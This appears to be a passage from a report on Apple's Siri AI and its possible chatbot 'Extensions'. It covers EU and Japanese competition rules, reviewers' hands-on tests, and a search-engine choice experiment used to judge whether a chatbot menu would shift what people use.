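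Inference Providing comes closer to what the Commission wants. It looks somewhat like the Trusted System Agent, because Apple's software sits between the outside model and the phone. But no source has connected the two, and pdfu's demonstration had no data limits like those in Apple's proposal. The outside model would also still work behind Siri's name and voice, which wouldn't give OpenAI's own assistant an equal chance to compete with Siri.

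The November developer preview wouldn't satisfy the law on its own either, because it makes apps more useful to Siri AI, while Article 6(7) is meant to help Siri AI's competitors make use of the iPhone.

### Japan's side-button option

Japan has a similar law for smartphones, the Act on Promotion of Competition for Specified Smartphone Software, which took full effect on 18 December 2025. Under Article 7, Apple may not prevent other companies from using iOS functions with the same performance that its own services get. The exceptions are broader than in the EU. Apple can restrict access for reasons such as cybersecurity, user privacy or protecting young people, if no less restrictive measure would work.

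With iOS 26.2, released that month, Apple let iPhone owners in Japan open another company's voice assistant instead of Siri by holding the side button. A user could start talking to Gemini, for instance, without first finding the app, if Google added support.

The Japanese option lets the side button bypass Siri and open another company's app, while Extensions would keep the user in Siri and show the other company's answer there. The button helps a rival that wants people to get into the habit of using its assistant. But by itself it doesn't let the assistant search messages or act in other apps, and it doesn't replace Siri's wake word.

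Apple hasn't withheld Siri AI from Japan, even though the law there also requires equal access. Japan's law has broader exceptions, which probably make the risk easier for Apple to accept because it can defend a restriction on privacy grounds. Japan's regulator also hasn't had a public dispute with Apple over Siri AI, as the Commission has, and that may matter too. Apple already has a working model for side-button access, but the Commission wants more than that. The harder question in Europe is what a rival assistant can do once it is open.

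### Mainland China

Apple can release Siri AI in the EU whenever it is ready to share the access, but in mainland China it first needs the authorities' permission. According to Стецюк's *Apple відклала запуск Siri AI для iPhone та iPad у ЄС*, the new Siri and Apple Intelligence features aren't available there because of local regulatory procedures. Companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public generally have to register it with the Cyberspace Administration, which also regulates what the models may output.

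Apple would probably find it difficult to get Siri AI's current design approved in mainland China, because it relies on models that Apple built with Google and runs partly in Google's data centres. Neither Google nor OpenAI offers its chatbot there, so a Chinese version of Extensions would also need different chatbots.

Apple planned to use a Chinese model for an earlier version of Apple Intelligence. In February 2025 Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, said Apple had chosen his company's AI for iPhones in China. That was almost a year before Apple announced its agreement with Google, and it isn't clear whether the plan extends to Siri AI. If it does, Apple would need to replace the Google-based server model with Alibaba's while keeping the rest of Siri the same. Inference Providing can already make that kind of swap, though nobody has reported that Apple built it for China.

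## Would a choice of chatbots change what people use?

If Apple only added names to Siri's menu, the chatbots people use would probably change only a little. In the closest experiment, researchers asked Google users which search engine they wanted, and about one in a hundred chose Bing. When the researchers first paid people to use Bing for two weeks, a third of those who switched chose to keep it. Extensions could change habits if it got people to try chatbots they didn't already know. How often they would want one depends on how much Siri AI can do by itself.

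### How good is Siri AI?

Reviewers have been testing Siri AI since June, mostly on their own phones and with requests they chose themselves. Such testing is a good way to find out what Siri AI can do, but not how often it succeeds. Apple has also changed the software several times since the first tests.

David Pogue, a technology writer, used the test versions all summer, then tried 125 requests on the finished Siri AI when iOS 27 came out in September. He concluded that it "replaces most Google searches, most ChatGPT or Claude interactions", as quoted in Six Colors' *David Pogue tests Siri AI* (2026). Jason Snell of Six Colors agreed that Siri AI works well. Snell wrote that the few requests that failed showed that Apple needs to connect it to more apps, including Health.

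Snell gives no count of the successes. Christoffel (2026) uses "over 100" for the requests Pogue tried, though the headline, *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone*, could be read as a count of successes.

Siri AI does best with quick questions, partly because it is easy to reach. In *The New Siri AI*, written during the summer's testing, Benjamin Mayo says the assistant has replaced his everyday use of other chatbots. He finds it much more convenient for a trivia question than opening the ChatGPT app.

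In July Viticci described a similar experience from his month with the test versions. He was walking to dinner in the Italian port of Gaeta when he saw a large ship and photographed it with Siri, which was available in the camera. About five seconds later Siri identified it as the Palinuro, an Italian navy training vessel. ChatGPT might have identified the ship just as well, but he estimated that it would have taken 20 to 30 seconds, because he would have had to take a picture, start a conversation and upload the image.

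Siri AI could also use what was on Viticci's screen. Apple Maps had suggested a mountainous route home to Rome, so he asked, in a mixture of English and Italian, for one with more motorway. Siri suggested joining the motorway at Cassino and created a route he could open in Maps.

The new Siri is better than the old one. In June, Pixel Envy's *Siri Takes on Siri, Now Old Enough to Drive* repeated a set of requests first tried in 2018, including one for a romantic Italian restaurant near the office. The old Siri had always had trouble with "near my office", but the new one handled it flawlessly.

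Results with personal data varied more. In June, a writer for Cult of Mac (2026) tried versions of Apple's demonstrations with his own data, and nearly all worked as well as Apple's. In July, Viticci wrote that personal context had never worked for him. Techlicious' *Is the New Siri Really Better*, also from July, reports that Siri couldn't find completed reminders about calling an accountant.

The age of the data may explain some of this. Viticci found that Siri was reliable with recent text messages but struggled with older ones, so a tester who asks about last week's dinner plans will get a better impression than one who asks about last summer.

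### When is a separate chatbot still better?

In his most telling comparison, Viticci searched for an old email to find out when his website, MacStories, had taken time off the previous summer. Siri AI found only a general mention of a colleague resting. ChatGPT Work, a version of ChatGPT for longer tasks, took a minute and listed the exact weeks. People can connect other assistants to their mail, and in this case one of them did better than Siri at searching it, which is supposed to be Siri's great advantage.

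He also asked Siri to get his latest screenshot and use a shortcut he had made to put a picture of a phone around it. Siri picked the wrong screenshot and couldn't do the two steps in a row. Longer requests often ended in an error message that didn't identify the problem.

Gurman tested Siri AI on several Apple devices in June and estimated that it was about six months behind the leading chatbots, according to RedShark News' *Siri AI reaction*. Apple and its competitors have all updated their products since then. Another June test, iDrop News' *Siri Finally Grows Up*, found Siri's answers accurate and concise, with links to sources, but without the depth of Gemini's.

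In *iOS and iPadOS 27*, a September review of the finished software, Viticci (2026) called Siri AI "a breath of fresh air" but still couldn't see it replacing ChatGPT for anything beyond a simple factual question. This is compatible with Pogue's seemingly opposite verdict from the same week if most of what people ask is simple. Suppose someone asks ten questions a day, nine about opening hours, film actors and the weather, and one about whether a clause in a lease is normal. Siri AI could replace most of that person's chatbot use and still be the wrong tool for the lease question, which matters most.

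Some of the failures may already be out of date. Viticci (2026), in *Siri AI’s Evolution Is Both Surprising and Obvious*, reports that Apple began giving Siri more abilities in Mail, Notes, Photos, Reminders and other Apple apps with the iOS 27.3 test versions. Apple's examples include archiving files that nobody has opened for a year. Health, where Pogue had trouble, isn't on Apple's list. Better connections to apps should help Siri find the right email or reminder, but they won't make its model better at analysing a spreadsheet.

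Some people may also turn to Apple's competitors when they reach Siri AI's daily limits, which start with iOS 27.3, because a free chatbot costs less than a larger iCloud+ plan.

People with harder tasks are therefore the most likely to want an outside chatbot. Many of them already have one on their phone, so Extensions would save them only a few seconds.

### Asking people to choose, and paying them to try

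*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) examines why Google has about 90% of the search market. People may think Google is better. They may also stay because switching is a nuisance, because they never think about it, or because they underestimate the alternatives.

The researchers recruited 2,354 people in the US who used desktop computers. Each installed a browser extension that recorded searches from two weeks before the first survey until two months after it. At the start, 96% used Google for most of their searches. The researchers gave one group no treatment and randomly assigned everyone else to one of three treatments. The table gives the results for people who had been using Google.

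| What the researchers did | How many moved to Bing at first | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Asked people which search engine they wanted, and helped them set it up | 1.2% | – |
| Paid $10 to use Bing for two weeks, then asked people to choose | 58% | 33% of those who had switched chose to keep Bing |
| Paid $10 to use Bing for two days, then gave no further instructions | 81% | Bing's share among those who had switched fell to 66% after one week and 46% after two months |

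About 19% of Google users who were offered $10 to use Bing for two weeks ended up choosing Bing, compared with about 1% of those who were only asked to choose a search engine. Both groups had the same choice and the same help, but many in the first group had just used Bing for two weeks. Among those who decided to stay with Bing, 66% said it was better than they had expected, and 57% said they had got used to it.

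Some people in the two-day group kept Bing because they had come to prefer it, but 42% of those still using it said they had forgotten to switch back or were too lazy to. A default can therefore keep people using a product even when they would prefer another.

The question alone had more effect on people who started with Bing, 14% of whom chose Google. Nearly everyone has used Google, so Bing users had a good idea of what they would get, while most Google users didn't know what Bing was like.

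Not everyone had a strong preference. Offering Google users $1 to use Bing for two weeks raised Bing's share among them to 31%, but offering $25 raised it only to 74%.

Allcott and colleagues then used a model based on these results to estimate the effects of several policies:

- Showing people a list of search engines when they first install Chrome, as the EU requires, would raise Bing's share by 1.3 percentage points.
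- Making Bing the default in every browser would raise it by 39 points. Many people would then be stuck with a search engine they liked less, a loss the researchers valued at $73 per person per year.
- Making Bing the default at first and asking people to choose later would cut Google's share by 15 points and leave users about as well off as before.

These are simulations, but observations from Europe support the first. The paper cites Decarolis, Li and Paternollo, who studied regulators' interventions in the EU and Russia and found that the EU's choice screen had only small effects.

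Microsoft supplied Bing data, and three of the five researchers had worked at Microsoft Research. A fourth had consulted for Google in litigation. The researchers disclosed all this, and the main result doesn't make either company look especially good.

### What carries over to chatbots?

As Bloomberg described it, Extensions is more like asking people which search engine they want than paying them to try a new one. Users would first install a chatbot's app and then turn it on in Settings. People who have never tried Claude might not open that menu, and those who have installed it probably already have an opinion of it.

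Inattention should matter too, because people who don't ask for another chatbot will keep getting Siri AI. It may also have hurt Siri's ChatGPT integration, which was off by default and, according to OpenAI, performed far below expectations.

In other ways, chatbots differ from search engines. A search for train times on Google works just as well if yesterday's searches were on Bing. But someone who has spent three months planning a kitchen with ChatGPT has measurements, prices and rejected ideas stored in that account, and would have to explain them again to Claude. Someone who pays $20 a month for one chatbot has another reason to stay. Allcott and colleagues found that the burden of switching search engines was negligible, but it may not be for a regular chatbot user.

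People also don't have to pick just one chatbot. Someone can ask Siri about a ship, ChatGPT about the kitchen and Claude about a lease. Trying a new chatbot for one question takes little commitment, and a user who gets a good answer may come back. Bing is the most hopeful comparison for Extensions, because one question asked through Siri could start the kind of experience that changed people's minds about that search engine.

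iPhone users can open the ChatGPT and Claude apps with one tap, without Siri, which limits how much a chatbot gains from being included in Siri or loses from being left out. Even so, saving a few seconds seems to affect habits. Mayo stopped opening ChatGPT for small questions because Siri was quicker to reach, not because he thought it was cleverer.

Apple's newer devices may not let people open a chatbot's own app instead of using Siri. In October, Apple announced HomeView, a $299 screen for the home that people control partly through Siri AI. According to MacStories, Apple has documented support for audio and video apps on it, along with small widgets. If HomeView can't run chatbot apps, the choice of chatbots in Siri would matter much more there than on a phone.

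Allcott and colleagues studied only desktop computers and warned that switching could be harder on phones, especially from search bars built into the operating system. Siri is a lot like those search bars. Japan might provide better evidence, since iPhone owners there can already open another company's assistant with the side button.

Another difference in Apple's favour is that many iPhone owners underrate the default, whereas Google users underrated the alternative. Snell wrote that he had "so thoroughly trained" himself not to use Siri that he struggles to remember it now works. Christoffel had long used Siri only for reminders, timers, music and messages. If such users gradually discover that Siri AI is useful, the next big change in their habits may be to use other chatbots less.

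Viticci expects this mainly among people who use ChatGPT for free, but he doesn't take it for granted. He thinks the technology industry underestimates ordinary people, who can tell when an assistant is useful and will compare Siri AI with ChatGPT.

### Would Extensions widen competition?

A choice of chatbots could change what people use, because ChatGPT is the only outside chatbot they can reach through Siri, and Extensions would make others available there too. Companies wouldn't each have to negotiate a deal with Apple, which would matter most to small companies that Apple has little reason to negotiate with. The planned App Store section might also introduce people to chatbots they had never heard of.

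Claude and Gemini would probably gain access to far fewer Apple devices than The Next Web's figure of more than 1.5 billion, because Siri's ChatGPT integration has always required a device that supports Apple Intelligence, and many iPhones in use don't support it.

The search experiment supports this argument only if Extensions leads people to try chatbots they haven't used before. Letting them ask a few questions for free and without an account, as they can with ChatGPT now, would encourage this much more than listing apps they have already installed.

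The opposing argument is that Apple would still decide which chatbots Siri offers and on what terms. Apple has several ways to do this, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

Apple could most directly influence which chatbots people use by choosing which ones to approve. If Extensions requires an entitlement, as Gurman's reporting suggests, Apple could keep a chatbot out of the menu however popular its app was. But Apple hasn't published any rules, and it might admit every company that meets a reasonable standard.

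Apple would also decide where the names appear. Anyone who doesn't know about the long press that Mendes described won't find ChatGPT in the Siri app. If Apple added ten chatbots there, their order might matter. *An engine not a camera* (2024) reports a field experiment on Google and Bing in which a search result's position had a larger effect on clicks when there were many candidates. A chatbot menu differs from a page of search results because people may open it with a name already in mind, but those without a favourite could easily pick the first one.

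Apple's commission on subscriptions probably has less effect on which chatbot people use. The commission reduces what a chatbot company earns from customers who pay through the App Store, and the company might raise its prices there to make up for it.

The largest advantage Apple would keep is Siri's access to the rest of the phone. Cult of Mac's reviewer praised Siri AI's access to "your entire digital life" and added that some would call it an anticompetitive advantage. Viticci notes, for example, that Claude can already work with Apple's Reminders app, but only through an older and more limited framework. Siri AI uses App Intents, so it can fetch tasks from particular sections of a list, although it included one from the wrong section when he tried this. Putting Claude in Siri's menu wouldn't necessarily give it the same access.

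Musk's companies have also argued that a place in Siri brings a chatbot more requests, which help it improve. In search, at least, this effect seems small. Allcott and colleagues estimated that if Bing had all of Google's data on searches and clicks, the share of its results that people click would rise from 23.5% to 24.8%. They consider this their most speculative finding, and chatbot companies learn from their users differently than search engines do.

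Extensions would probably increase competition among the outside chatbots more than competition between them and Siri. Claude and Gemini would get what ChatGPT already has, but Siri AI would still answer first and have the best access to the phone. ChatGPT might lose some users to Claude and Gemini, or gain some if the new menu were easier to find.

Apple could do more for its rivals by offering every new iPhone owner a free trial of several chatbots and asking a few weeks later which they wanted to keep. This would resemble the policy that worked best in the search simulations, but Apple has little reason to show customers that another company's assistant is better.
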